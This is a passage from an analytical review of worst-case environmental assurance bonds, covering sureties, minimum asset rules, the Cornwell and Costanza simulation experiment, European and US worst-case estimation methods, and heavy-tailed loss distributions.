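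A surety can protect itself by asking for collateral, which is property it can keep if it has to pay out, but this brings back the liquidity problem. If the surety asks for 20 per cent of the $1 billion bond in cash, it takes the company's entire $200 million and could still lose the other $800 million. If it asks for the full amount, the company needs as much cash as it would for a direct deposit and also has to pay the surety's fee. Costanza and Cornwell's figures leave out collateral, so they understate the cost for the companies that most need a surety.

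They also suggested that small companies could form associations to share the burden. Suppose fifty companies like the one in the example each contribute $20 million, which they can afford, to a $1 billion fund. If each company bears only a fiftieth of any harm it does, the safety programme saves it just $180,000 a year, a tenth of what it would save with no bond. The association would therefore have to take the responsible company's own assets first and inspect its members. It might do the inspections well, since companies in the same business know a lot about each other's shortcuts.

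The fund may also be too small. If none of the fifty companies runs the programme and their accidents are independent, there is about a 40 per cent chance each year that at least one of them causes a disaster. That would empty the fund, leaving nothing to pay for a second disaster. With the programme, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. But accidents may not be independent, since companies that use the same new technology may share a flaw that nobody has found. And in an industry with only three or four companies, there are very few to share the risk.

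### Should companies that cannot pay stay out?

Costanza and Cornwell's bluntest reply was that keeping such companies out is "exactly the desired effect". In their view, a business that cannot bear financial responsibility for a risk should not pass the cost on to the public. They preferred that small companies switch to safer activities that need only small bonds, and they expected start-ups to lead in developing these activities.

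This point has some merit. In the example, a company without a bond expects to pay $2 million a year for accidents (1 per cent of $200 million), while the public suffers $10 million of harm on average. The company will therefore go ahead with an activity that earns it $3 million a year, although society would be better off without it.

But a company can be unable to pay for the worst case and still do more good than harm. Shavell's 2005 article examines a rule that requires a minimum level of assets to start an activity, and proves that the best minimum is always lower than the full harm. Suppose a company has $950 million and might have to pay $1 billion. It has nearly as much to lose as a company that could pay in full, so it runs the safety programme, and it escapes only $50,000 of expected liability a year. A $1 billion requirement would shut it down to prevent that $50,000 shortfall,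 even if its activity were worth $24 million a year to society.

Shavell also proves that the best requirement is zero if the average gain from the activity is at least as large as the expected harm when nobody takes care ($10 million a year in the example).

Shavell's model may be more favorable to small companies than reality is. He assumes that the government knows the size of the harm, how its probability depends on care, and how much people tend to gain from the activity. A regulator who knew all that would have little need for a worst-case bond. He also treats each party's assets as fixed. In an earlier model by Pitchford, which Shavell discusses, owners respond to an asset requirement by investing more in the company, which makes it more careful. Shavell's rule, however, only requires people to own the assets, which they can keep using. A deposit of the same size costs more and would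 presumably keep out more companies.

The result also depends on what kind of precaution people can take. In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, changed the model so that care makes the accident smaller, and found that banning judgment-proof people from the activity completely could be best. A company with $200 million gains nothing from a containment wall that cuts the harm from $1 billion to $500 million, because it loses everything either way. It still has at least a weak reason to make the disaster less likely. Costanza and Cornwell's reply is therefore strongest for activities where safety mostly means limiting the damage.

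Jacob (2021) described the effects of minimum asset requirements as mixed when technology may change. Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley (2021) studied how bonds interact with bankruptcy in the clean-up of mine waste.

A regulator could also ask for a smaller bond. The company in the example will run the safety programme once it has about $556 million of its own money at stake, because 0.9 per cent of that is $5 million. Kuusela describes a disagreement over how large the bond should be. Costanza and Perrings wanted it to cover the worst probable damage, while Herriges and colleagues wanted it just large enough to make the company comply. Mathis and Baker compared the first kind of bond to social insurance and the second to a deposit on a bottle.

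The smaller bond costs less to carry, but it would leave $444 million of the harm unpaid. Setting it also requires knowing how much the programme reduces the chance of disaster. If the reduction were 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.9, the company would need $833 million at stake before it would pay for the programme. A regulator who doesn't know the odds cannot work out how large the smaller bond should be, and this is the best argument for basing the bond on the worst case.

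### When the regulator keeps the money

Kuusela's study of logging shows that a bond's effect depends heavily on whether the company expects to get it back. In his model, a government leases a forest to a logging company and wants it to follow rules that protect the remaining trees, such as keeping logging roads narrow and controlling the direction in which trees fall. The company chooses what share of the rules to follow, *x*, from 0 to 1, at a cost of *c(x)*. It also posts a bond *B*, from which the government deducts a penalty *P(x)*. The penalty is zero if the company follows all the rules and equals the whole bond if it follows none.

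If the company trusts the government, it chooses *x* to minimize *c(x) + P(x)*. It follows all the rules only if every shortcut would cost it more in penalties than it saves. Now suppose there is a chance *r* that the government never returns the bond, whatever the company does. The company then minimizes

*c(x) + (1 − r)P(x) + rB*

The last term doesn't depend on the company's behavior, so it has no effect on how carefully the company logs. The penalty still affects its care, but only with weight *1 − r*.

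Suppose full compliance costs a company $600,000. If the company trusts the government to return the bond, a bond of just over $600,000 makes complying cheaper than ignoring the rules. If the company has a 25 per cent chance of losing the bond even if it complies, the government has to ask for $800,000, and the complying company's expected loss from the bond is $200,000. At 50 per cent, the bond has to be $1.2 million and the expected loss is $600,000. A government that companies distrust therefore needs larger bonds, which increase the amount companies risk by trusting it. Companies in the model refuse to take part if posting the bond costs too much, so beyond some level of distrust no bond can secure full compliance. Kuusela considers using international payments for forest protection to make up for this, but finds that the amount needed may be much higher than expected.

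For a $1 billion bond, distrust of the regulator would drive companies away long before it made them careless about safety. Suppose there were a 5 per cent chance that the regulator would wrongly keep a one-year bond. For a company that had deposited its own money, the value of the safety programme would fall only from $9 million to $8.55 million. But the company's expected loss on its deposit would be $50 million, which would double the carrying cost.

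Kuusela's repayment risk can arise without corruption. It includes fiscal crises, political turmoil, and staff changes that leave companies unsure when or on what terms they will get their money back, as well as red tape that delays repayment unreasonably. In a country with strong courts, delay seems a more realistic danger than confiscation, and each extra year would cost the company in the example another $50 million. Officials have a reason to delay, since they may be blamed for a disaster if they release the bond too early but lose nothing by asking for another year of data.

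An agency can also easily delay a refund when the company bears the burden of proof, because it can keep the money by remaining unconvinced. The jeweller would have to invent a theft to keep the deposit.

In *Environmental Bonds*, a critical assessment from 1998, Torsello and Vercelli add that the agency may use part of the account to pay its management costs and to encourage research into reducing environmental risks, provided that enough remains to insure the public. This gives the agency a reason to hold on to deposits, as Perrings's 1989 rules do. The condition seems to limit the agency to spending the interest, since spending any of the deposit itself would leave too little to cover the worst case. But at 3 per cent, a $1 billion deposit would earn $30 million a year, which the agency would lose by releasing the bond.

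The quasi-judicial body that Costanza and Cornwell proposed would help, as long as its budget did not depend on the deposits. Kuusela would also avoid "all-or-nothing" bonds for logging, partly because companies may distrust a scheme in which the whole refund depends on the last inspection. He prefers to deduct penalties in proportion to a company's violations. But he thinks that returning the bond in stages would probably be unrealistic where institutions are weak, because repeated inspections are expensive. A worst-case bond relies on staged releases, so it needs a regulator that is both trusted and well funded.

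### Alternatives to a deposit

Shogren and colleagues also considered four other ways in which employers keep workers honest: efficiency wages, rising wage profiles, trust funds and tournaments.

An efficiency wage is higher than what the worker could earn elsewhere, so she has something to lose if her employer fires her. A government could similarly pay farmers more than it costs them to protect a river, and stop paying anyone it catches polluting. Farmers need no money up front, but the public has to pay possible polluters, and the threat is only as large as the payments the farmers still expect to receive. To put another $800 million at stake for the company in the example, the government would have to promise it future payments worth that much.

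With a rising wage profile, the employer pays the worker less than she is worth in her early years and more later on. The deferred wages build up into a kind of bond, which she loses if she steals. A regulator could do something similar with a subsidy that grows after every clean year. Such a subsidy would protect the public least at the start, when people know least about a new activity. Deferred pay also recreates the jeweller's temptation, because an employer can save money by finding a reason to fire the worker just before her pay goes up.

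Paying into a trust fund in instalments would be easier to finance than a deposit. But if the company in the example paid in $50 million a year and a disaster happened in the third year, the fund would hold only $150 million.

In a rank-order tournament, the employer rewards whoever does best compared with the others. This suits farm pollution better than a bond does, because a wet spring affects every farm along the river and doesn't change which farmer was the most careful. The same three economists, Govindasamy, Herriges and Shogren, returned to the idea in *Nonpoint Tournaments* (1994). If the harm is a rare catastrophe, though, no company would have had one in most years, so the regulator would have to rank companies by their precautions. For a new technology, it may not know which precautions work.

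## Laboratory and computer-model tests

The only published experiment on the worst-case bond itself seems to be a computer game. Cornwell and Costanza asked volunteers to run a simulated firm that at first paid for damage after it happened and later had to post a bond. The players earned much more profit per unit of waste under the bond, but a large part of the improvement may come from the game's design.

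### Running a firm for sixty years

Cornwell and Costanza wanted to observe how people respond to a bond rather than rely on economic models of how they should. In their computer game, the player runs a firm that makes an unnamed product and starts with assets of 5,000, in arbitrary units. The firm sells about five units of the product a year at a price of 8, for revenue of about 40. The player decides how much to produce and how much to spend on reducing waste, and the computer makes these decisions if the player does nothing.

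The waste the firm discharges builds up in the environment. Above a certain total, there is a chance of an environmental disaster each year, and this chance grows with the total.

At a random point between years 20 and 40, the game pauses and the player sees a message that the bonding system is now in force. The firm deposits 1,400, the regulator's estimate of the worst case. From then on, payments for damage come out of the deposit. Each year the firm gets a refund, which is larger if it has discharged less waste. It also gets a quarter of the interest, while just over half goes to an environmental research fund and the rest stays in the account.

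The game also includes what Cornwell and Costanza call uncertainty, a number between zero and one that the computer draws at the start of each game. It stands for all the reasons a polluter might not pay in full, such as escaping detection or winning in court. If the number is 0.3, the firm pays 70 per cent of the usual charge for damage. Players never see this number and can only guess it from their bills.

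Thirty-six people played 101 games between them. They included EPA staff, public policy students at the University of Maryland, and students and academics from a marine laboratory on Chesapeake Bay and from the University of Stockholm. Cornwell and Costanza told the players to maximize profits, but added that they might also want to think about limiting environmental damage, partly because bad press could hurt sales.

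### What the players achieved

A player's score was the firm's total profit divided by its total waste. Cornwell and Costanza also ran 33 games with no player, and the average score still more than doubled, from 4.552 before the bond to 9.706 under it. They attributed the rise to the game's starting conditions and the interest on the deposit, and corrected for it by subtracting the no-player average from the players' scores.

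Players still scored higher under the bond after this adjustment. Cornwell and Costanza used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. In their version with five factors, the bond added 7.178 points to a player's score (standard error 1.194) and was the strongest predictor. Together the five factors explained about 32 per cent of the variation in scores.

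Players also improved with practice, by about one point per game. Scores were 0.226 points lower for each year of a player's age, so a 60-year-old would score about seven points less than a 30-year-old, a difference nearly as large as the effect of the bond. Cornwell and Costanza suspected that "computer phobia" explained the older players' lower scores.

They had also expected the bond to help most when uncertainty was high, but uncertainty had no significant effect on scores under either system, and its effect did not differ significantly between the two. Uncertainty was significant in a larger regression with eight factors, but its estimated effect was 107 points for a move from zero to one. In the separate regressions, the estimate was about four points under the bond and less than one point before it, so the larger figure deserves little weight.

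Cornwell and Costanza suggested that players might have responded to uncertainty if they had been told how much there was. This is plausible, but the main argument for a worst-case bond is that it works when nobody has this information. The uncertainty in the game was also only a hidden discount on a polluter's bill, so we can learn little from it about how people treat the unprecedented dangers that concerned Perrings.

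### Why the bond looked so good

Cornwell and Costanza reported that the old system produced more than four times as much waste per unit of profit as the bond. This comparison seems to use the adjusted scores, which leave out what the computer achieved by itself. Their regression lines give rough averages for the players at a middling level of uncertainty, assuming that they subtracted the computer's average for each system separately:

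| Profit per unit of waste | Before the bond | Under the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 4.6 | 9.7 |
| Players' improvement on the computer | About 2.5 | About 9.4 |
| Players' actual score | About 7.0 | About 19.1 |

The players' actual score was therefore about 2.7 times as high under the bond, while the computer's was 2.1 times as high.

Subtracting the computer's score also doesn't fully correct for its head start. Suppose a player produces half as much waste as the computer throughout the game and earns the same profit. The player's score is then twice the computer's under both systems. Subtracting the computer's score gives an improvement of 4.6 points before the bond and 9.7 points under it, so the bond appears to have added about five points even though the player did nothing differently. Five points is most of the 7.2 that the regression attributes to the bond.

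As a ratio, which is a fairer comparison, the players scored about 1.5 times as much as the computer before the bond and about twice as much under it. That is still an improvement, but the bond always came second, after players had had at least 20 simulated years of practice. Cornwell and Costanza acknowledged that the pause at the switch also gave players a chance to rethink their strategy. Starting half of the players with the bond would have made it possible to separate its effect from that of practice.

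The statistics also treat about 200 scores as if they came from 200 different people, although there were two scores per game and some people played much more often than others. Men scored higher than women overall, for example, but not in their first games, and only one woman played more than three times. One frequent player could therefore strongly influence the results, and the standard error of 1.194 is unreliable.

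It is also unclear why the bond would have made players more careful, because the game's equations gave them less financial reason to cut waste once it was in place. At a middling level of uncertainty, each unit of waste costs the firm 2 before the bond, but under the bond it reduces the firm's refund by only 1. The damage itself comes out of the deposit, which costs the firm a little interest in later years. The firm also pays for disasters directly before the bond, but afterwards that money comes out of the deposit. Under the equations, players don't get back what is left of the deposit in year 60, so they had no final refund to protect.

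The firm's share of the interest on a deposit of 1,400 is 28 a year, which is large for a firm with sales of about 40. This interest counts as profit however much the firm pollutes, as long as the deposit lasts. The deposit counts as a cost in the year the firm pays it, but the computer's scores suggest that the bond was still a good deal overall.

Players did not see these equations, so they may have cut waste because they believed their deposit was at stake. That would fit Costanza and Cornwell's view that people give more attention to costs they face in advance. Players may instead have been responding to the pause or the hint about the environment. The experiment does not show which explanation is correct.

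The simulated firm could also easily afford the bond, which was 28 per cent of its starting assets, and the game has no rule for bankruptcy. It therefore leaves out both the liquidity problem and the judgment-proof problem. Aghakazemjourabbaf and Insley (2020) study bankruptcy using a computer model of a copper mine that has to clean up its waste while the price of copper moves at random. They prove that a bond has no effect on the best decisions of a firm that cannot declare bankruptcy. A firm that can declare bankruptcy and has posted no bond produces too much waste and leaves the government with the clean-up. Requiring a bond solves both problems. By this reasoning, Cornwell and Costanza tested the bond on the kind of firm that needs it least, although the mine model assumes a perfect rationality that real managers lack.

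The game also leaves out the research that Perrings hoped a bond would encourage. The worst-case estimate is fixed at 1,400, and a player cannot pay for a study to lower it. No regulator has to decide whether the evidence justifies a refund, because the computer records exactly how much waste the firm has discharged.

Cornwell and Costanza called their results preliminary and planned further experiments in which they would tell players more about uncertainty and vary the timing of the switch. No replication appears to have been published. EconPapers, an online index of economics research, lists only 11 citations of their paper.

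### A scoring model for oil companies

Costanza also co-authored a later computer model that compares ways of guaranteeing that oil companies will plug their wells and remove their platforms. *A decision model for financial assurance instruments in the upstream petroleum sector* (Ferreira, Suslick and colleagues, 2004) uses it to assess which of ten instruments would be most acceptable to both regulators and companies. The model adds up opinions and does not simulate anyone's decisions about safety or waste.

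Ferreira and colleagues scored each instrument from 1 to 5 on fourteen criteria, using the views of bond specialists and others in the field. Seven criteria reflect what regulators want, such as being able to collect the money quickly after a default. The other seven reflect what companies want, such as low up-front costs, tax advantages and "an easy way out". The model multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds up the results. It then gives regulators and companies equal influence over the final ranking.

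Surety bonds ranked first, with a weighted average of 4.4 out of 5 from regulators and about 3.6 from companies. Insurance ranked second overall because companies liked it, although some regulators complained that it moved liability to the insurer without giving the company much reason to comply. A cash deposit paid in full upfront, the form Costanza and Cornwell originally proposed, scored 4.1 with regulators but only 1.5 with companies. This was the lowest score companies gave any instrument, and the largest gap between the two groups.

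Ferreira and colleagues noted that the ranking matched what regulators already did. This is weak confirmation, since the people who supplied the scores had formed their opinions from the existing system. The top scores for surety bonds also depend on the job being bonded, since the cost of plugging a well is much easier to estimate than the cost of a worst-case harm.

They made a similar distinction themselves. They thought bonds were best suited to the predictable costs of closing a site, and might also cover accidents, but only if the probabilities are known and the possible damage is "not catastrophic or irreversible". This is a much narrower role than Costanza had proposed in the early 1990s.

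### Later experiments on deposits and liability

Other economists have since tested refundable deposits as a way to make countries keep environmental agreements. In *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Cherry and McEvoy (2013) had players decide whether to join an agreement and pay a deposit. If enough joined, the members then chose how much to contribute to a project that benefited everyone, and those who kept their commitments got their deposits back. If too few joined, everyone got their deposit back and contributed whatever they liked.

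The deposits worked almost perfectly when the agreement needed every player to join, but much less well when it needed only some of them, and in some of those cases they made things worse. When an agreement needs everyone, no one can free-ride by enjoying the benefits without paying a deposit or contributing.

In a later experiment, *Refundable Deposits as Enforcement Mechanisms in Cooperative Agreements* (2017), the same economists, Cherry and McEvoy, made the project's benefits uncertain. Deposits remained highly effective, and even deposits too small to deter cheating could help. They concluded that paying a deposit helps players coordinate, presumably because each can see that the others are serious. This is encouraging for treaties, but it probably doesn't apply to a single firm posting a bond with a regulator, because the firm has no partners to reassure. The refunds were also much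 easier to administer than a worst-case bond's, since the experimenters could see who had contributed.

Experiments on liability have studied the problem that bonds are supposed to solve. Angelova, Attanasi and Hiriart (2012), in *Relative Performance of Liability Rules*, compared strict liability, negligence and no liability. People invested more in safety under either form of liability than under none, but the difference was much smaller than theory predicted, mainly because they invested a lot even when they would not have to pay for an accident. If managers behave the same way, requiring a bond would improve safety by less than standard models imply. But laboratory volunteers don't have shareholders, so they may be more willing than managers to spend money on safety.

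Angelova and colleagues also found that investment in safety did not depend on whether the firm could afford to compensate its victims, as their theory had predicted. This finding is compatible with Shavell's argument, because a firm that cannot pay in full may still stand to lose enough to take care.

By contrast, Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, in *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, found that firms that could not pay in full invested too little. In their experiment, two firms jointly caused harm, and each could spend money to make it smaller. Angelova and colleagues studied precautions that make an accident less likely but no less harmful, and Kim and Koh's model suggests that this difference may explain the contrasting results. But the experiments also differed in the number of firms and the liability rules, so the comparison is only suggestive.

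## How worst cases are estimated in law and official practice

Cornwell and Costanza programmed their game with a fixed worst case of 1,400. A real regulator has to estimate this figure and defend it to a company that would prefer a smaller one. European regulators do this routinely for factories and chemical stores. US federal agencies had to describe worst cases, but not estimate their monetary cost, from 1979 until the government withdrew the requirement in 1986.

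### From a list of hazards to a bill

*Financial Provision for Environmental Liabilities* (Bradley, Corrigan and colleagues, 2017) is a guide to these calculations published by IMPEL, a network of European environmental regulators. For accidents, it recommends an amount equal to the largest liability that a risk assessment identifies, including the cost of hiring someone else to do the repairs if the company has disappeared. For simple operations, a regulator can use a formula such as a fixed sum per tonne of waste, but a complex site needs its own calculation.

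Ireland's method comes closest to a worst-case bond. A company lists everything that could go wrong at its site and scores each event from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for consequence. It then picks the plausible event with the worst consequences and describes what would escape, how much, by what route, and what it would damage. It adds up the cost of stopping the pollution and repairing the damage. Ireland's environmental agency checks the result, which requires staff who know enough to challenge it. By the end of 2016, companies had produced costings of €815 million for 163 Irish sites, although this total includes the known cost of closing sites as well as the cost of possible accidents.

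According to AWN Consulting, a firm that prepares these assessments, the Irish agency's 2006 guidance let companies use a median scenario, and many ended up with too little money set aside. The agency has required the plausible worst case since 2014.

*Financial Provision* (Bradley, O'Riordan and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up report for IMPEL, applies a draft version of the Irish method to an illustrative dairy that processes more than 200 tonnes of milk a day next to a river and above a limestone aquifer. A leak from the milk tanks into the river scores 4 for likelihood and 4 for consequence, which multiply to 16, the highest score on the site. A fire and a leak from the fuel tank each score 3 for likelihood and 4 for consequence, for a combined score of 12. The company uses the combined scores to decide which precautions are most urgent.

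Only the consequence score matters for choosing the worst case. The milk leak, the fuel leak, the fire and a flood all score 4, and the example estimates the cost of the fire and the fuel leak combined, with 50 tonnes of contaminated firewater and 22.5 cubic metres of oil soaking into the ground. The largest costs are €210,000 to dispose of oily soil, €200,000 to pump out and treat groundwater for a year, and €200,000 for a temporary water supply. The total is €1,105,520, or €1,547,728 with a 40 per cent contingency.

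This number is easy to defend because a company that objects has to dispute a particular line, such as the charge of €150 per tonne for disposing of hazardous soil. Detailed bills also make mistakes easier to find. The example lists six months of site management at €25,000 a month but charges only €25,000 in total. If the monthly rate is right, the company should provide another €175,000, including the contingency.

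### What "plausible" leaves out

The dairy's worst case assumes an oil spill of less than half its 50-cubic-metre fuel tank. The bill also leaves out the milk leak, which could kill the fish in the river. Houses stand 100 metres from the site, but the bill includes no money for neighbours who fall ill, because the Irish method covers only environmental costs. Costanza and Perrings wanted their bond to compensate injured people too, so it would have to be larger.

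Spain excludes unlikely disasters with an explicit rule. A company estimates the probability of each possible accident and scores its damage on an index that reflects the likely cost of repair but is not in euros. It multiplies the two to get the accident's risk. Starting with the least damaging accident, it then adds up the risks until they reach 95 per cent of the site's total. The company sets the amount of its financial guarantee by the most damaging accident in this group and can ignore anything worse when doing so.

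The 2018 report by Bradley and colleagues works through this rule for a fictitious plant with ten possible accidents. These are the four most damaging:

| Accident | Probability | Damage index | Share of total risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire across the whole site that spreads outside | 1 in 310,000 | 498,962 | 0.02% | Excluded |
| Fire across the whole site that stays inside | 1 in 1,290 | 343,420 | 3.21% | Excluded |
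| Fire in one part of the site | 1 in 46,500 | 264,331 | 0.07% | Excluded |
| Chemical spill from a storage tank | 1 in 1,690 | 243,646 | 1.74% | Sets the amount |

The fire that stays inside the site is more damaging and more likely than the tank spill, but the rule excludes it because the three fires together make up only 3.3 per cent of the total risk. Most of the total risk comes from two small, frequent spills. A company with frequent small leaks could therefore exclude a serious accident without making it any less likely.

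Tiny differences can also change the result. The six least damaging accidents account for 94.96 per cent of the risk. If they had reached 95 per cent, the company could have ignored the tank spill too, and the accident setting the amount would have had an index 23 per cent lower. The figures are invented, so they don't show how often this happens.

For the tank spill, the company has to clean 1,334 tonnes of soil and about 27,000 cubic metres of groundwater, at a cost of €607,697. Adding 10 per cent for preventive measures gives €668,467. The report doesn't estimate the cost of the fires.

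The Spanish rule doesn't always exclude the worst accident. In another example, a leak of liquid fertiliser is the most damaging accident on a farm's list, but it still sets the amount because it accounts for nearly all of the farm's risk. The bill, €587,612 before the extra 10 per cent, covers breeding and releasing 10,000 fish and 25 otters. The rule is most likely to exclude rare disasters, which a worst-case bond is meant to cover.

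The Dutch method mostly avoids probabilities. It assumes that an accident has already happened and bankrupted the company, according to IMPEL's online summary. The regulator adds up the cost of removing chemicals from the site, cleaning the soil and groundwater, and cleaning nearby rivers or lakes. In the published example, a chemical terminal's largest tank or store holds 22,393 tonnes. Removing the contents would cost €11,196,500, cleaning the soil €711,600 and cleaning the water €425,000, or about €12.3 million in total.

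The method counts only the largest store because its designers thought a single accident was unlikely to affect several at once. It also divides the estimated cost of cleaning the water by ten, because that estimate assumes the largest possible leak and a smaller one is more likely. Without this division, the terminal would need about €16.2 million.

The method also omits some pollution from toxic chemicals that dissolve in a river. It charges for clean-up if the company can contain the pollution in time, but otherwise charges nothing, because nobody can clean the river once the chemical has spread. This makes sense for a fund that only pays for clean-up, but a company may need to provide less money for irreversible harm than for harm that someone can repair.

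| | Ireland | Spain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident that sets the amount | The plausible event with the worst consequences | The most damaging accident within 95 per cent of total risk | Loss of the largest store |
| Damage it covers | Soil, water, air, habitats and species | Soil, water, habitats and species | Stored chemicals, soil and water |
| Main omission | Events the assessor finds implausible | Severe accidents with a small share of the risk | Accidents involving several stores; pollution nobody can remove |
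| Amount in the published example | €1,547,728 | €668,467 | €12,333,100 |

The amounts show that a regulator can produce a defensible figure for familiar accidents. Firefighters know how factories burn, contractors know what it costs to dig up oily soil, and the quantity of fuel or chemicals on the site limits how bad a spill can get. Because the amounts come from different kinds of site, they don't show which country is strictest.

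None of this helps much with a new chemical, because its effects are not on any standard list of hazards. In their 2017 guide, Bradley and colleagues warn that estimates of the largest liability depend on their assumptions and on how comprehensive the method is. For a new chemical, the assessor would have to make assumptions about nearly everything that matters.

### The American worst-case rule

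American officials had to deal with unknown effects more directly. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before taking a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, issued binding rules for these statements in 1978, which took effect for most agencies in July 1979.

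The rules applied when an agency lacked important information about possible harm. The agency had to get the information unless the cost was exorbitant. If it was, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to provide a "worst case analysis" and indicate how probable the worst case was. It didn't have to set any money aside or choose a safer project.

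*Don't Gut Worst Case Analysis* (Yost, 1983) defended the requirement when CEQ was considering weakening it. Yost, who had been CEQ's general counsel when it wrote the rules, stressed that the requirement applied only in rare but important circumstances, when an agency wanted to take an action that might have severe effects but did not know what they would be. Without such a rule, an agency could use its ignorance as a reason to say little about the danger.

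CEQ had proposed that agencies analyse the worst case only if its probability passed a threshold. Some commenters objected that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely but severe harms, and CEQ dropped the proposal in 1984. A threshold is also hard to apply when agencies are analysing the worst case because nobody knows its probability.

Critics thought the requirement encouraged speculation. CEQ (1985) was also concerned that it had led courts to push agencies beyond the "rule of reason", which requires an impact statement to discuss only what is reasonable. An opponent of a dam or a pesticide programme could ask a court to stop it by arguing that the agency had not considered a bad enough outcome.

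When CEQ (1986) withdrew the requirement, it called worst-case analysis "unproductive and ineffective" and said it could lead to "endless hypothesis and speculation". CEQ had received 184 comments on its proposed replacement, including 81 from business and industry and 30 from public interest groups. Most commenters supported a change, but we can't tell from this whether the analyses had led to better decisions.

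The new rule still required agencies to say what they didn't know and why it mattered. They also had to summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible harm using generally accepted methods. They still had to consider unlikely catastrophes if credible evidence supported them and they weren't "pure conjecture". A 1988 article in the Michigan Law Review, *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, supported the change and described the new test as a qualitative probability threshold.

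The new test resembles Perrings's focus loss, which also leaves out disasters that are too hard to believe. But the two can lead to different results for something new. A toxicologist might not be surprised if a new solvent caused cancer, because related chemicals do, even though there is no evidence about the solvent itself. Perrings would include the cancer in the bond. An agency following the 1986 rule could leave it out if it decided that the evidence about related chemicals was not enough.

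A federal appeals court in the western United States continued to require worst-case analysis after 1986 because, it reasoned, the duty came from earlier court decisions about NEPA as well as from CEQ's rule. The dispute reached the Supreme Court in a case about a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. One unknown was the resort's effect on a herd of mule deer. The appeals court had held that if the Forest Service couldn't get adequate information, it had to make reasonable projections of the worst possible consequences.

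In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned that decision and held that NEPA itself does not require a worst-case analysis. The Court accepted that CEQ's old rule may have been a permissible reading of the Act, but CEQ had since replaced that rule. The decision was about what Congress had required, so it doesn't show that worst cases are impossible to estimate or that a legislature couldn't require such estimates.

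The 1986 test has also been rescinded. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the 1977 executive order that had told CEQ to write binding rules, and the next month CEQ rescinded all of its NEPA regulations, effective in April. Agencies now follow their own procedures under the Act, which Congress amended in 2023 to limit impact statements to reasonably foreseeable effects. In May 2025, the Supreme Court held in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* that judges should defer substantially to agencies' decisions about what to include. Agencies can still analyse a worst case, but neither NEPA nor CEQ requires it.

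The complaint about speculation is more serious for a bond than for an impact statement. An agency could describe a frightening outcome in an impact statement and still go ahead with the project, but a company may have to come up with another billion dollars if a regulator counts the same outcome when setting the bond.

### Too little or too much

If the bond is too small, a company may find it cheaper to default than to clean up. Suppose a company posts a $4 million bond and then causes a spill that will cost $10 million to clean up. If the regulator can't recover the cost from its other assets, the company can abandon the site, lose the $4 million and save $6 million. A bond of at least $10 million would remove this incentive.

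A bond can also be larger than it needs to be. The company in the earlier example would already run its safety programme with $556 million of its own money at stake. Raising the deposit to $1 billion would add about $22 million a year in carrying costs. It would leave more money for victims but would not make the company any more careful. Any amount above the largest possible harm would not help victims either, because the regulator would never need to draw on it.

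The regulator therefore wants to know the largest possible harm, but for some activities there is no clear maximum. Statisticians call a distribution of losses "heavy-tailed" if very large losses, though rare, are much less rare than they would be under a more familiar distribution such as a bell curve. For example, suppose every accident costs at least $1 million, and the chance that it costs more than *x* million dollars is

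*P(L > x) = 1/x*

One accident in ten then costs more than $10 million, one in a thousand more than $1 billion, and one in 100,000 more than $100 billion. An analyst who considers accidents ten times rarer gets a worst-case loss ten times larger.

To set a bond, the analyst has to choose a cutoff. The table compares this distribution with a thin-tailed one, for which the chance of a loss above *x* million dollars is *e^(−x/145)*. With the parameters used, the loss that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being exceeded is the same in both.

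| The analyst ignores losses rarer than | Thin-tailed bond | Heavy-tailed bond | Carrying cost of the heavy-tailed bond, at 5 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 accident in 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $50 million |
| 1 accident in 100,000 | $1.7 billion | $100 billion | $5 billion |

Two analysts can agree about every probability and still disagree about how unlikely a disaster has to be before a company can ignore it. With the thin tail, they will ask for fairly similar bonds, but with the heavy tail, one will ask for a bond a hundred times larger than the other's. More research on the activity can't settle this disagreement. A legislature could choose the cut-off, but that would be a political decision about how much risk the public should bear.

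In practice, the analysts probably wouldn't agree about the probabilities either. After a hundred accidents drawn from the heavy-tailed distribution, there would be about a 90 per cent chance that none had cost more than $1 billion, so the accident record could look reassuring simply because it was short. In their 2017 guide, Bradley and colleagues suggest using past claims to set default amounts for accidents and mention the records of the international oil spill funds as a possible model, but they advise caution because the data are limited.

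Losses do have a limit, since an accident can't destroy more than what exists, but a limit is useful for setting a bond only if it is reasonably low. The amount of fuel in the dairy's tank provides such a limit. An organism that can reproduce after it escapes, however, may do far more harm than the amount released would suggest. A regulator estimating the worst harm from an AI model would also have no physical quantity from which to calculate a useful limit.

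### Other ways to set the amount

A regulator could ask for the expected loss instead of the worst case. In the heavy-tailed example, if the analyst counts every loss above $1 billion as exactly $1 billion, the average loss per accident is about $7.9 million. Moving the cut-off to $100 billion raises the average only to about $12.5 million. The expected loss is much more stable than the worst case, and it would be a sensible starting point for an insurance premium, since an insurer can pool payments from many companies. But $7.9 million from one company would pay for less than 1 per cent of a $1 billion disaster. The regulator would also need to know the probabilities of losses of different sizes to calculate the expected loss.

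A high percentile is a compromise. The 99th percentile of the heavy-tailed distribution is $100 million, and a bond of that amount would pay in full for 99 accidents out of 100. The remaining accident would have an even chance of costing more than $200 million. The regulator also still needs to know the shape of the distribution, at least up to the chosen percentile. Spain's 95 per cent rule looks similar, but it adds up shares of risk instead of ranking all possible losses, so it can exclude a fire that is more likely than the accident it selects.

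A legislature could set a cap, such as $500 million for every company in an industry. Companies would know how much they needed, and insurers and sureties would know the most they could lose. The regulator wouldn't have to defend a separate forecast for each site. But a single cap would be too high for a company that could do only $50 million of harm and too low for one that could do $5 billion. For harm above the cap, victims would have to rely on liability or on the government.

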